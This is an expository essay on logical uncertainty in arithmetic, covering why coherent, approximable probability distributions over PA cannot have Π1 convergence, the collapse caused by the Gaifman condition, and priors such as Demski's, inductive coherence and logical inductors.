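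PA with all the true Π1 sentences added is consistent, and Jeroslow's theorem does not apply to it because no program can decide its theorems in the limit. Showing that φ is a theorem requires finding a Π1 sentence from which PA derives φ and checking, without end, that this sentence has no counterexample. "φ is a theorem" is therefore a Σ2 claim. The theory is also incomplete. According to Salehi and Seraji, Petr Hájek proved in 1977 that it leaves some Π2 sentence undecided.

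### Putting the Π1 sentences first

The list construction shows how an attempt to include every true Π1 sentence fails. If the denial of Con(PA) comes before anything on the list that conflicts with it, the program accepts the denial and must later reject Con(PA), which is a true Π1 sentence.

Putting all the Π1 sentences first would leave the program with exactly the true ones, because PA refutes the false ones and the true ones never conflict with each other. But there are infinitely many Π1 sentences, and the verdict on a later sentence, such as the twin prime conjecture, would have to wait for the verdicts on all of them, including "there is no twin prime pair above 73", "there is no twin prime pair above 103" and so on. Although each Π1 verdict eventually stops changing, there may be no stage by which they have all stopped.

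The list could instead alternate between Π1 sentences and other sentences. Every verdict then depends on only finitely many earlier ones, so it settles. But the program sometimes accepts a sentence that conflicts with a true Π1 sentence later in the list. This happens with every ordering that a program can produce, by Jeroslow's theorem.

### How close a coherent distribution can come to being computable

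Feferman observed in 1960 that PA can define complete consistent extensions of itself. Mercier and colleagues built on this in 2026 to prove that coherent distributions can be approximable. According to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior*, Demski had already proposed a coherent, approximable distribution in 2012. The 2026 paper also proves that no coherent distribution is simpler than approximable.

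A program cannot even produce lower bounds that rise towards the correct probability of every sentence. In a coherent distribution, P(φ) and P(not φ) sum to 1, so a lower bound of b on P(not φ) gives an upper bound of 1 − b on P(φ). A program that approached every probability from below would therefore also approach every probability from above. By stopping when the two bounds were close enough, it could compute the distribution to any requested accuracy, which is impossible. Upper bounds that fall towards the correct values are impossible for the same reason.

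The mixtures that Mercier and colleagues use to obtain intermediate probabilities give some true Π1 sentences probability 0. For example, suppose a mixture consists of five complete extensions, each of which a program can decide in the limit. By Jeroslow's theorem, each extension lacks some true Π1 sentence. The conjunction of these five sentences is true and equivalent to a Π1 sentence, but none of the extensions contains it, so the mixture gives it probability 0.

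Their proof of the lower bound also suggests a second route to the main result. The proof uses the earlier construction, which turns a distribution into a complete extension by accepting only sentences with positive joint probability. We can apply this construction to an approximable distribution P by running it with a halting oracle. The oracle can determine whether any guess for P(φ) after stage N differs from the guess at N by more than, say, 1/1000, because a search for such a guess halts exactly when one exists. The program can therefore find P(φ) to any accuracy and carry out the construction.

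Suppose P had Π1 convergence. The negation of a true Π1 sentence would have probability 0, so the construction would never accept it. The result would be a complete consistent extension of PA that contains every true Π1 sentence. A program with a halting oracle could decide which sentences belong to this extension, which contradicts Jeroslow's theorem. So P gives at least one true Π1 sentence a probability below 1. This proof is shorter if one already has Jeroslow's theorem, but it doesn't show how low the probabilities go.

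A halting oracle moves the conflict from Π1 to Π2 sentences. A program with this oracle can run the list construction on PA together with the true Π1 sentences, and so approximate a coherent distribution that is certain of all of them. Hájek generalised Jeroslow's theorem to every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, and his version implies that the complete extension built this way lacks some true Π2 sentence.

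### What the 2013 theorem is about

No coherent, approximable distribution has Π1 convergence, so Sawin and Demski's theorem is vacuously true when read as a claim about such distributions.

This conclusion doesn't require full coherence, because the proof about G used only the derivation assumption and the negation assumption. Suppose a reasoner satisfies both, and some stage is settled for its sentence R. Then S is a true Π1 sentence from which PA derives either R or its denial, so belief in R must tend to 1 or to 0. If it tends to 1, the guess at N* was below 1/2, so later guesses can't exceed 5/8. If it tends to 0, the guess at N* was at least 1/2, so later guesses can't fall below 3/8. Both cases are contradictory.

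So no stage is settled for R, and the reasoner's belief in R keeps changing by more than 1/8 forever. R is the sentence that a settled stage exists, so it is false. Its denial is a true Π2 sentence, and the reasoner's belief in that denial never settles. Every reasoner to which the proof about G applies has a sentence of this kind. In the abstract MIRI published, the theorem concerns "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities". If that phrase means that belief in every sentence has a limit, then either the unlisted coherence properties are weaker than these two assumptions or no computable reasoner has them all.

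Reasoners that satisfy both assumptions do exist, so the proof about G has something to apply to. Here is one. Call a Π1 sentence together with a derivation of φ from it in PA an argument for φ. A program can put all the arguments for φ in a numbered list, starting at 1, and strike off an argument when it finds a counterexample to the Π1 sentence. Let a be the number of the first surviving argument for φ, and b the number of the first surviving argument for its denial. The program sets its belief in φ to

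b / (a + b).

The program's belief in the denial of φ is a / (a + b), so its beliefs in φ and the denial always add up to 1. It treats "not not φ" as φ. If φ follows from a true Π1 sentence, one argument for φ is never struck off, so a eventually stops growing. Every argument for the denial starts from a false Π1 sentence, so the program eventually strikes it off, and b grows without limit. Belief in φ then tends to 1, as the derivation assumption requires.

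This reasoner would probably do well on twin primes. "For every x above 10 there is a pair of twin primes between x and 2x" is a Π1 sentence, because the search for each x is finite, and it implies that there are infinitely many pairs. If this sentence is true, as number theorists expect, the reasoner's belief in the twin prime conjecture tends to 1. But if neither φ nor its denial follows from a true Π1 sentence, both a and b grow forever, and the belief may rise and fall depending on which list most recently lost its first argument. This happens with the sentence R for this program.

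Beliefs can also fail to settle because of the order in which proofs arrive. A proof that φ implies ψ rules out φ being true while ψ is false, so it tends to lower belief in φ and raise belief in ψ. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses this to show how someone who chooses which proofs a reasoner sees can lower the reasoner's belief in a sentence by proving that it implies many others, or raise that belief by proving that many others imply it.

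*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a method by Sam Eisenstat that resists this manipulation and whose beliefs converge to a coherent distribution. If the method's evidence includes every theorem of PA and a program can carry out the updates, the limit is coherent with PA and approximable. The 5/8 bound then applies, so the method lacks Π1 convergence.

### Long sentences and short ones

G is short if the program it describes is short, but S also contains a numeral for N*, which may still be enormous. For example, we can change any program that approximates a coherent distribution so that it outputs 0 and 1 alternately for every question during the first 10^(10^10) stages. The change takes a few lines and doesn't affect any of the limits, but N* now has at least ten billion digits.

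A coherent, approximable distribution can therefore be right about every Π1 sentence that anyone will ever write down. Start with one that gives positive probability to every sentence consistent with PA, and condition it on the conjunction of all the true Π1 sentences shorter than a million characters. There are finitely many of these, so their conjunction is a single sentence with probability above 0. The new distribution is certain of all of them and is still coherent and approximable. Its program has to contain the conjunction, or equivalent information, which nobody knows how to obtain. The argument with R and S still applies, but the true Π1 sentences to which the new distribution gives low probability are all at least a million characters long.

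## First response: keep learning from examples and give up computation

A reasoner that need not be computable can satisfy the full Gaifman condition. Its probability for "all x are F" then equals the limit of its probabilities for "0 to n are all F" as n grows. The condition is attractive because it lets a reasoner become confident of a general law from evidence.

Let L be the law that all ravens are black, where each raven has a number 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let E_n be the evidence that the first n ravens are black. L implies E_n, so the probability of L given the evidence is

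P(L | E_n) = P(L) / P(E_n).

This tends to 1 exactly when P(L) is above 0 and P(E_n) falls to P(L) as n grows. The second requirement is the Gaifman condition for this law. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) proves the same equivalence for universal claims in general.

The effect shows up in two simple priors, the probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. The first prior gives 10% to L and 90% to the hypothesis that a separate fair coin toss decides each raven's colour. The second gives 10% to L, 80% to the coin hypothesis, and 10% to a world in which every numbered raven is black but some raven without a number is white. Hutter and colleagues describe such a world, whose unnumbered objects are like the non-standard objects in some models of PA.

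| Black ravens seen | P(L) under the first prior | P(L) under the second prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 78% | 44% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 49.8% |
| 20 | 99.999% | just below 50% |

Under the second prior, P(L) is 10% and P(E_n) falls to 20%, so the probability of the law given E_n never exceeds one half. Evidence about numbered ravens cannot distinguish the law from the world with the unnumbered white raven.

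Mercier and colleagues later drop the Gaifman condition, but they first give several reasons for ignoring unnumbered objects. An empiricist may hold that the full sequence of observations settles every question. Someone who accepts that other objects might exist can still say that the reasoner will only ever meet those in the sequence. Statisticians also define the long-run behaviour of their methods in terms of such sequences.

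The case is stronger still in arithmetic. An unnumbered raven is at least conceivable, but an unnumbered natural number is not.

### Priors that can learn

Gaifman and Snir start with the language of arithmetic and add empirical symbols, such as a predicate H where H(13) means that toss 13 of a coin lands heads. A world settles which empirical sentences are true, and arithmetic is the same in every world. Their probabilities satisfy four axioms:

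- Two sentences that are true in the same worlds have the same probability.
- A sentence that is true in every world has probability 1.
- If no world makes both φ and ψ true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).
- The probability of "there is an x with A(x)" is the least upper bound of the probabilities of finite disjunctions "A(n₁) or … or A(n_k)".

The fourth axiom is the Gaifman condition. The second and third resemble the two conditions for coherence, but with truth in every world replacing provability in PA. So if Goldbach's conjecture is true, it is true in every world and has probability 1, whether or not anyone can prove it.

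In return, the reasoner can learn a great deal about the empirical part. Suppose it conditions on the result of each toss in turn. Gaifman and Snir prove that its belief in any sentence of the language then tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds with prior probability 0. This includes sentences that no finite number of tosses can verify or refute, such as "infinitely many tosses land heads", which has the same form as the twin prime conjecture.

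The exception matters because the prior determines which worlds are exceptional. A reasoner certain that the coin is fair gives probability 1 to "infinitely many tosses land heads" and never revises it. In a world where every toss after the tenth lands tails, the reasoner is wrong forever. This is consistent with the theorem because the fair-coin prior gives such worlds a total probability of 0. Gaifman and Snir compare the result to the law of large numbers and say that it does not justify any particular prior. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long convergence takes.

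Hutter and colleagues call a prior dogmatic if it assigns probability 0 to a sentence that is true in some world, because conditioning can never raise a probability of 0. They show that even a uniform prior can do this. Suppose a prior treats all 2^n possible colourings of the first n ravens (black or not) as equally likely, for every n. After a thousand black ravens, it still assigns probability 1/2 to the next one being black. It assigns probability 0 to the law that all ravens are black, so it is certain that a non-black raven exists.

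Their remedy is to build the prior out of whole worlds. They work in higher-order logic, which also quantifies over functions, but the idea is easier to follow in a first-order language. Call a world separating if every true sentence "there is an x with A(x)" has a true instance A(t), where t is a name in the language. The construction has three steps:

1. List all the sentences that are true in at least one separating world, as χ₁, χ₂, χ₃ and so on.
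2. For each i, choose a separating world in which χ_i is true.
3. Give that world the weight 1/(i(i + 1)), adding the weights together if the same world is chosen more than once.

The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, and they sum to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen worlds in which it is true. Each χ_i has positive probability, at least 1/(i(i + 1)), because it is true in its own world. The Gaifman condition also holds. In a separating world, a universal claim is false only if one of its named instances is false, so the total weight of the worlds where the first n instances are true but a later one is false shrinks to 0 as n grows.

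Hutter and colleagues name the requirement that every χ_i have positive probability after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event singled out in advance does not happen if its probability is zero. They prove that a prior can confirm every universal hypothesis that holds in some separating world if and only if it meets both this requirement and the Gaifman condition. Under such a prior, the probability that all ravens are black tends to 1 as observations of black ravens accumulate, and so does the probability that the next raven is black.

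A stronger form of open-mindedness would give positive probability to every sentence that has a model of any kind. Hutter and colleagues show that this requirement can conflict with the Gaifman condition. For example, the axioms of PA and the negation of Con(PA) hold together only in models with non-standard numbers, and these models get no weight under the Gaifman condition.

### The collapse into arithmetical truth

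Gaifman and Snir build the truths of arithmetic into their worlds. One might hope to keep the Gaifman condition and assume only what PA proves, so that some doubt about unproved sentences remains. Mercier and colleagues prove that this is impossible: if P is coherent with respect to PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition, then P gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. (Their theorem as printed has a product where the additivity condition should have a sum, but the proof needs the sum.)

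The proof goes up the arithmetical hierarchy one level at a time, starting with the Σ1 and Π1 sentences. A true Σ1 sentence is a theorem of PA, so coherence gives it probability 1. Suppose instead that the Σ1 sentence "there is an x with F(x)" is false. For each n, PA refutes F(n) by a finite calculation, so it also refutes "F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)", and each of these disjunctions has probability 0. By the Gaifman condition, the probability of "there is an x with F(x)" is the limit of their probabilities, which is 0. Π1 sentences are equivalent to negations of Σ1 sentences, so every true Π1 sentence has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0.

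At the second level, suppose first that the Σ2 sentence "there is an x such that for every y, F(x, y)" is true. As in Sawin and Demski's theorem, it follows from a true Π1 sentence. That Π1 sentence has probability 1 by the first level, so by coherence the Σ2 sentence does too.

Suppose instead that the Σ2 sentence is false. Then for every number a, "for every y, F(a, y)" is a false Π1 sentence and has probability 0. Any finite disjunction of these sentences also has probability 0. By the Gaifman condition again, the probability of the Σ2 sentence is the limit of the probabilities of these disjunctions, so it is 0 too. Its negation, a true Π2 sentence, therefore has probability 1.

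For the twin prime conjecture, the Π1 sentences are "there is no twin prime pair above 0", "there is no twin prime pair above 1" and so on. If there are infinitely many pairs, all these sentences are false, so the reasoner gives each of them probability 0. By the Gaifman condition, it also gives probability 0 to "there are only finitely many twin primes". Π1 convergence alone does not require this last step.

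The same two arguments apply at every later level. A true Σ3 sentence has a true Π2 instance, which has probability 1, so the sentence does too. A false Σ3 sentence has only false Π2 instances, so the Gaifman condition gives it probability 0. Since every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one at some level, the only distribution that meets both requirements puts all its weight on the set of truths about the standard numbers.

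A reasoner with this distribution has no uncertainty about arithmetic. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the reasoner is certain of it before checking any even numbers. The condition allows the reasoner to learn from examples about ravens and coins, but leaves it nothing to learn about arithmetic.

A short, finite list of basic axioms is also enough for the collapse, in place of all of PA, because the first level uses only PA's ability to carry out finite calculations. If the first-order version of a prior like that of Hutter and colleagues includes addition and multiplication, the conjunction of these axioms is a single sentence with positive probability. Once the reasoner conditions on it, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1.

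### Why no program can approximate the result

Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, meaning that no formula T(x) in the language of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of true sentences. Suppose there were such a formula. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence D would be provably equivalent to "T does not hold of the code of D". If D were true, T would not hold of its code, and if D were false, T would hold of its code. Either case contradicts the assumption that T holds of exactly the codes of true sentences.

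Now suppose that a program approximated the distribution from the last section, with guesses M_n(φ) that converge to P(φ). Each limit is either 0 or 1, so φ is true exactly when

there is an N such that for every n > N, M_n(φ) > 1/2.

The language of arithmetic can describe the runs of a program, so it can express this condition as a formula about the code of φ. That formula would define arithmetical truth, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

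The same argument applies to a program with a halting oracle, and to a program with a further oracle for the halting problem of those programs. Arithmetic can describe the correct answers of these oracles, although PA may be unable to prove them. No number of such steps produces a program that can approximate the distribution. Mercier and colleagues state the general conclusion that no arithmetical formula defines a distribution that is coherent with PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition, even if the language also contains empirical predicates.

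Gaifman and Snir observe that the difficulty rises with each level of the hierarchy. An ordinary program can approximate the correct values for Π1 sentences alone. A program with a halting oracle can do the same for Π2 sentences, because the oracle can determine whether each Π1 or Σ1 instance is true. Π3 sentences require a stronger oracle, and so on without end, since the Gaifman condition applies to formulas of every complexity.

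### Measuring only the empirical part

Gaifman and Snir knew that their probabilities are undefinable as functions on all sentences, so they proposed measuring difficulty on a smaller class, the elementary sentences. These are simple empirical statements, such as "toss 13 lands heads", and their combinations using "and", "or" and "not". The probabilities of elementary sentences, together with Gaifman and Snir's four axioms, determine the probabilities of all other sentences. On this measure, a prior is computable if a program can calculate its values on elementary sentences to any accuracy.

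The fair-coin prior is computable in this sense, because any particular sequence of n results has probability 1/2^n. But it gives "toss 13 lands heads, and Goldbach's conjecture is true" probability 1/2 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. The program for elementary sentences doesn't help determine which, because under the axioms the answer depends on the truths of arithmetic.

Mercier and colleagues object that this measure makes the arithmetic pointless, because arithmetic was added to assign probabilities to more complex scientific hypotheses, and the elementary sentences contain no arithmetic apart from numerals. They also reject measuring difficulty on a limited class of arithmetical sentences, because computable priors would then cover only sentences with bounded quantifiers. They instead give up the Gaifman condition, which leads to the coherent, approximable distributions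 described earlier.

The objection seems right for logical uncertainty, where the arithmetic is the whole subject. But the measure is reasonable for a statistician who takes mathematics as given and wants to learn about coins, because it separates the difficulty of the empirical assumptions from that of the mathematics used to draw conclusions from them.

Even so, the repair does not make learning from examples computable. Gaifman and Snir prove that every computable prior gives probability 0 to some law that a computer could follow. Their argument develops a diagonal construction they credit to Putnam. Given a computable prior, a computer can generate a sequence of tosses by choosing, at each step, the result with the lower probability given the results so far. It can compare the two probabilities only to a finite accuracy, so it may choose a result with a probability slightly above 1/2,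 but it can keep that probability below 0.6. The prior then gives the first m results together a probability below 0.6^m, which is less than 1% for m = 10. The law "the tosses follow this sequence" therefore has probability 0, and the reasoner never comes to believe it, however long the tosses obey it.

A halting oracle is enough to avoid this failure for laws which say that every number passes a finite check, where the check may mention the results of tosses. If no world satisfies such a law, some finite part of it is impossible, and a program can find that part by searching. A halting oracle can therefore determine which of these laws are possible. Gaifman and Snir show how to use this information to build a prior that gives positive probability to every possible law. They describe this as a general trade-off in which a prior becomes less dogmatic only by becoming harder to compute.

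Giving more complex hypotheses positive probability requires priors that are harder to compute, and no prior definable in arithmetic does this for all of them. Consider the hypothesis that toss n lands heads exactly when n is the code of a true sentence of arithmetic. Gaifman and Snir express it as a single sentence, K, by stating the rules that truth obeys, such as that a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are. K is true in one possible world. Suppose that a prior gives K positive probability. Then a sentence φ of arithmetic is true exactly when "K, and the toss numbered by the code of φ lands heads" has positive probability. If an arithmetical formula defined the prior on elementary sentences, this equivalence would give an arithmetical definition of arithmetical truth, contrary to Tarski's theorem. So every prior that is definable in Gaifman and Snir's sense gives K probability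 0.

This also shows that the repair cannot help a prior of the kind that Hutter and colleagues want. Their prior gives positive probability to every sentence that holds in some separating world. In a first-order language with arithmetic, the conjunction of K and the basic axioms is such a sentence. Conditioned on those axioms, the prior is therefore undefinable even on statements about individual tosses.

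### A defence of the incomputable ideal

According to Demski, Hutter's distribution represents the inductive power that a reasoner could have if it could always arrive at correct mathematical beliefs. Demski says Hutter accepts that the distribution is not computable because it is not meant to represent uncertainty about undecidable mathematical statements.

This fits the main example in the 2012 paper, in which an agent observes ravens and wonders whether all of them are black. But the paper also has practical aims. Its stated motivation is automated reasoning with uncertain knowledge, and it sketches an agent that reasons by induction and uses its degrees of belief to choose actions. Hutter and colleagues call this agent "fictitious" because it would have to perform incomputable operations. They say the main challenge for future work is to find reasonable approximation schemes.

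They also outline how an approximation might work. The weights after the first m worlds add up to 1/(m + 1), so the first 100 worlds determine every probability with an error below 1%. For a finite set of sentences, this leaves only finitely many questions, but they include whether certain sentences are true in any separating world, which no program can decide in general. The argument from Tarski's theorem shows that once the language contains arithmetic, no program's guesses converge to the right probabilities for all sentences.

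Hutter's defence is therefore reasonable for an ideal standard, which specifies what an agent with perfect mathematical knowledge should conclude about the physical world, even if nobody expects to build one. But Demski wanted a distribution that a program could approximate, and that expressed doubt about mathematical statements that no proof settles, whereas the ideal reasoner has no doubt about them.

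The ideal also doesn't show how a limited reasoner should approximate it. Matching the ideal on Π1 sentences and their consequences would be a natural first step. The proof about G applies to any program that does this and whose beliefs in a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Such a program repeatedly comes close to rejecting a sentence that the ideal reasoner is certain of.

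## Second response: keep coherence and computation, and stay unsure of unprovable universal claims

A reasoner can instead keep coherence and computation, and give up Π1 convergence. Its beliefs still converge to a coherent distribution, but if PA cannot prove a true universal claim, such as Con(PA), belief in that claim may settle at 0.8 or 0.95 instead of 1. Demski's 2012 prior already worked this way. Later proposals also left such claims uncertain, and mainly improved the reasoner's beliefs before they settle.

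### Drawing sentences at random

Demski's prior draws sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. Here the process starts with the axioms of PA, and P(φ) is the chance that φ ends up in the resulting theory T. The process draws short sentences more often than long ones, for example by writing sentences in bits and tossing a coin for each bit. A 20-bit sentence then has weight 2^-20, or about one in a million, and each further bit halves the weight.

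Every sentence has positive weight, so with probability 1 the process eventually draws it. When it draws φ, either φ enters T or T already refutes φ, and in the second case "not φ" enters T when the process draws it. T therefore grows into a complete consistent extension of PA, which makes P coherent. As in the list construction, a program can approximate P by searching for contradictions a little longer at each stage.

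For a simplified example, let U be a universal claim that PA neither proves nor refutes. Suppose that U has weight 2^-20, its denial has weight 2^-22, and no other sentence bears on either. Whichever of the two the process draws first enters T and excludes the other. So

P(U) = 2^-20 / (2^-20 + 2^-22) = 4/5 = 0.8.

Verifying instances of U leaves P(U) at 0.8, because each instance is a theorem of PA and T implied it from the start.

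Checking instances does affect the program that approximates P. The example could also include the sentences "k is the smallest counterexample to U", one for each number k, with a combined weight of 2^-21. If U is true, all of these sentences are false, but the program cannot rule out the sentence for k until it has checked k. Until then, that sentence lowers the probability the program assigns to U.

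| Combined weight of named counterexamples not yet refuted | Estimate for U |
|---|---|
| 2^-21 (nothing checked) | 57% |
| 2^-22 | 67% |
| 2^-23 | 73% |
| 2^-25 | 78% |
| 0 (the limit) | 80% |

The estimate rises as the checks refute one named counterexample after another, which resembles ordinary learning from examples. The last 20% belongs to the bare denial of U, which no check refutes because it names no particular counterexample. If U is true, this 20% is the weight of extensions in which the counterexample is larger than every standard number.

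### Drawing programs instead of sentences

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues modify the prior so that it draws programs. They feed a random string of bits to a universal computer, a machine that can run any program written in bits, and read the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with T, the process adds every sentence on it to T. Otherwise, it discards the list.

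A sentence is now likely if a short program outputs it, even if the sentence is long. Suppose a program of w bits outputs only φ, and φ is consistent with PA. The first random string begins with this program with probability 2^-w, so P(φ) is at least 2^-w. One draw can also add an infinite theory to T if some program lists its sentences.

To approximate this prior, stage n uses 2^n random strings of 2^n bits each. It runs each string for 2^n steps and searches for contradictions using proofs of length up to 2^n. The estimate for φ is the probability that φ is in the resulting theory. An exact calculation would have to cover 2^(4^n) combinations of strings, which is more than 10^308 at stage 5. Nobody could use the scheme, but it shows that a program can have certain properties.

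The change improves how the estimates behave before they converge. It does not produce Π1 convergence, because some program outputs only the negation of U, and the process may draw that program first.

### Recognising patterns before finding proofs

Inductive coherence excludes some of the arbitrary guesses that coherence in the limit allows, by imposing conditions on sequences of sentences. Call a sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … quickly computable if a program can write down φ_n in a time bounded by some fixed power of n. Proving φ_n may take far longer. For all quickly computable sequences, an inductively coherent program must satisfy three conditions:

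- M_n(0 = 1) tends to 0.
- If PA proves that each φ_n implies φ_(n+1), then M_n(φ_n) converges.
- If PA proves, for each n, that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true, then M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) tends to 1.

The conditions apply to a program's belief in the nth sentence at stage n, so the program cannot meet them by waiting for each proof. For example, let every φ_n be a theorem, and let ψ_n and χ_n both be "0 = 1". Then exactly one of the three is true, so M_n(φ_n) tends to 1, even if the shortest proof of φ_n is much too long to find by stage n.

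A sequence that repeats one sentence forever is also quickly computable. Garrabrant and colleagues use such sequences to prove that the limit of the estimates is coherent. The 5/8 bound therefore applies, and no inductively coherent program has Π1 convergence.

The conditions limit how a program can spread its remaining doubt over possible counterexamples. Let ψ_n be the sentence "some number up to n is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture". Each ψ_n implies the next, so M_n(ψ_n) converges. Belief at stage n in "n is the smallest counterexample" therefore tends to 0, because ψ_n is true exactly when either ψ_(n−1) is true or n is the smallest counterexample. A program can thus keep a belief of 20% that a counterexample exists while giving almost no probability to the smallest one being the number it has reached.

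Inductive coherence does not guarantee sensible guesses about facts that look random. For a distant digit of π, it requires the probabilities of the ten possible values to sum to nearly 1, but each probability need not be near 1/10.

### Beliefs as prices

*Logical Induction* replaces such lists of conditions with a single criterion about betting. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's belief in φ on day n as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. If the belief is 0.7, anyone can buy or sell shares in φ for 70 cents. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps outputting new theorems of PA.

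A trader is a program that, each day, writes a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far. An efficient trader writes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The trader's cash and shares have a total value under each way of marking sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days and all permitted markings, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

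The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then. From that day on, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, which means the reasoner isn't a logical inductor.

Similar trades force the prices to settle and their limits to be coherent. If a price moved between 40 cents and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and gain 20 cents each time. Suppose instead that φ and ψ exclude each other and that their prices settle at 30 cents each, while "φ or ψ" settles at 70 cents. A trader could sell one share of "φ or ψ" and buy one share each of φ and ψ. The payouts would cancel, leaving a profit of 10 cents, and the trader could repeat this every day.

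It is not obvious that any program can set such prices, because traders respond to the prices and sentences can refer to them. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so there is no price at which the trader does nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require strategies to be continuous, so that a small change in price causes only a small change in the order. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling does neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines the efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the large trader has essentially nothing to gain. When the sentence about its own price is restated for each day, its price tends to 50 cents.

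### Why the price of "PA is inconsistent" stays above zero

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states that the limiting beliefs of a logical inductor are non-dogmatic, so they are 1 only for provable sentences and 0 only for refutable ones. PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so belief in it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

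An example shows why. A trader buys one share in "PA is inconsistent" when the price first falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on.

| Shares bought | Total spent | Value if PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $1 |
| 3 | $0.875 | $3 |
| 10 | $0.999 | $10 |
| 100 | just under $1 | $100 |

The trader can never lose more than $1. PA never proves its own consistency, so on every day some permitted marking values each share at $1. If the price tended to 0, the number of shares would grow without bound, and the trader would exploit the reasoner. The price's limit must therefore be above 0. (To satisfy the continuity requirement, the trader would have to make each purchase gradually over a small range of prices.) The limit's minimum distance from 0 and 1 depends on the sentence's complexity.

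PA is consistent, so these shares never pay out. The trader gains only under markings that make PA inconsistent, and the criterion counts those gains because the theorem prover never rules those markings out. Someone who valued the shares by what is true of the standard numbers would see no gain, and could accept a price that tends to 0.

This doubt also prevents the failure in Sawin and Demski's theorem. Let G again be the sentence that belief in G falls below every positive bound at arbitrarily late stages, where the beliefs are now those of a logical inductor. If G were true, belief in it would settle at 0. By non-dogmatism, PA would then refute G, but PA does not refute true sentences. So G is false, and belief in it settles above 0, say at 0.2.

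Then, for a suitable N, "belief in G is at least 0.1 from stage N on" is a true Π1 sentence that implies the denial of G. A reasoner certain of this sentence would have to reject G. A logical inductor believes the denial of G only to degree 0.8, so by coherence it believes the Π1 sentence to degree 0.8 at most. It remains uncertain of this true sentence, but it never gives a true sentence a limiting belief of 0.

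### What a logical inductor learns anyway

Logical inductors become confident about theorems well before anyone proves them. For any sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, the inductor's belief on day n in the nth theorem tends to 1, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. If the beliefs fell below 0.9 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy an underpriced theorem, wait for its proof and make a profit of at least 10 cents.

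Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general, and the program's nth run takes far more than n days. The sentence "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" is short, and the completed run would prove it. A logical inductor assigns high probability to this sentence by day n, long before the run ends, except perhaps for finitely many values of n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

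A logical inductor learns about consistency in the same way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, let C_n be the sentence "no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols". Each C_n is a theorem of PA because it can be proved by checking the finitely many candidate proofs of that length. The inductor's belief in C_n on day n therefore tends to 1. For example, if f(n) is 10^(10^n), then C₃ covers proofs of up to 10^1000 symbols, which no computer could check one at a time.

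| Sentence about PA | Belief |
|---|---|
| No contradiction has a million or fewer symbols. | tends to 1 |
| No contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols (belief on day n). | tends to 1 |
| There is no contradiction of any length. | settles strictly between 0 and 1 |

The same holds for programs that run forever when PA cannot prove that they do. A logical inductor always assigns some probability to such a program halting. But for a sequence of such programs, its belief on day n that the nth program halts within f(n) steps tends to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a logical inductor therefore learns to trust PA to remain consistent for any specified length of time.

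Logical inductors also handle the digits of π, which inductive coherence does not. If no efficient trading strategy can predict a sequence of very distant digits, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth digit in the sequence being a 7 tends to 10% as n grows. Each probability moves to 0 or 1 once the theorem prover reaches that digit.

### From single sentences to infinite theories

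Non-dogmatism applies to one sentence at a time, so it would allow doubt to accumulate over an infinite list. Let T₀ be PA, and for each k let Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ together with Con(Tₖ). The consistency claims Con(T₀), Con(T₁), … are all true. Non-dogmatism requires the conjunction of the first k claims to have positive probability for each k, but these probabilities could tend to 0, for example as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ….

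Uniform non-dogmatism rules this out. It requires that for every theory that is consistent with PA and whose sentences a program can list, there is a fixed ε > 0 such that the conjunction of the first k sentences has a limiting probability of at least ε for every k. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Demski's 2012 paper with the first formal statement of this condition they know of. Logical inductors meet it, so they give positive probability to the entire sequence of consistency claims being true.

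The true Π1 sentences are also jointly consistent, but uniform non-dogmatism does not apply to them because no program can list them. If one could, another program could solve the halting problem by running any given program p while checking the list for the Π1 sentence "p never halts". After finitely many steps, either p would halt or the sentence would appear.

The argument behind the 5/8 bound shows that no coherent, approximable distribution could extend the guarantee to this theory. A logical inductor can therefore give positive probability to each true Π1 sentence, and to the joint truth of any list of them that a program can produce, but not to the joint truth of all of them.

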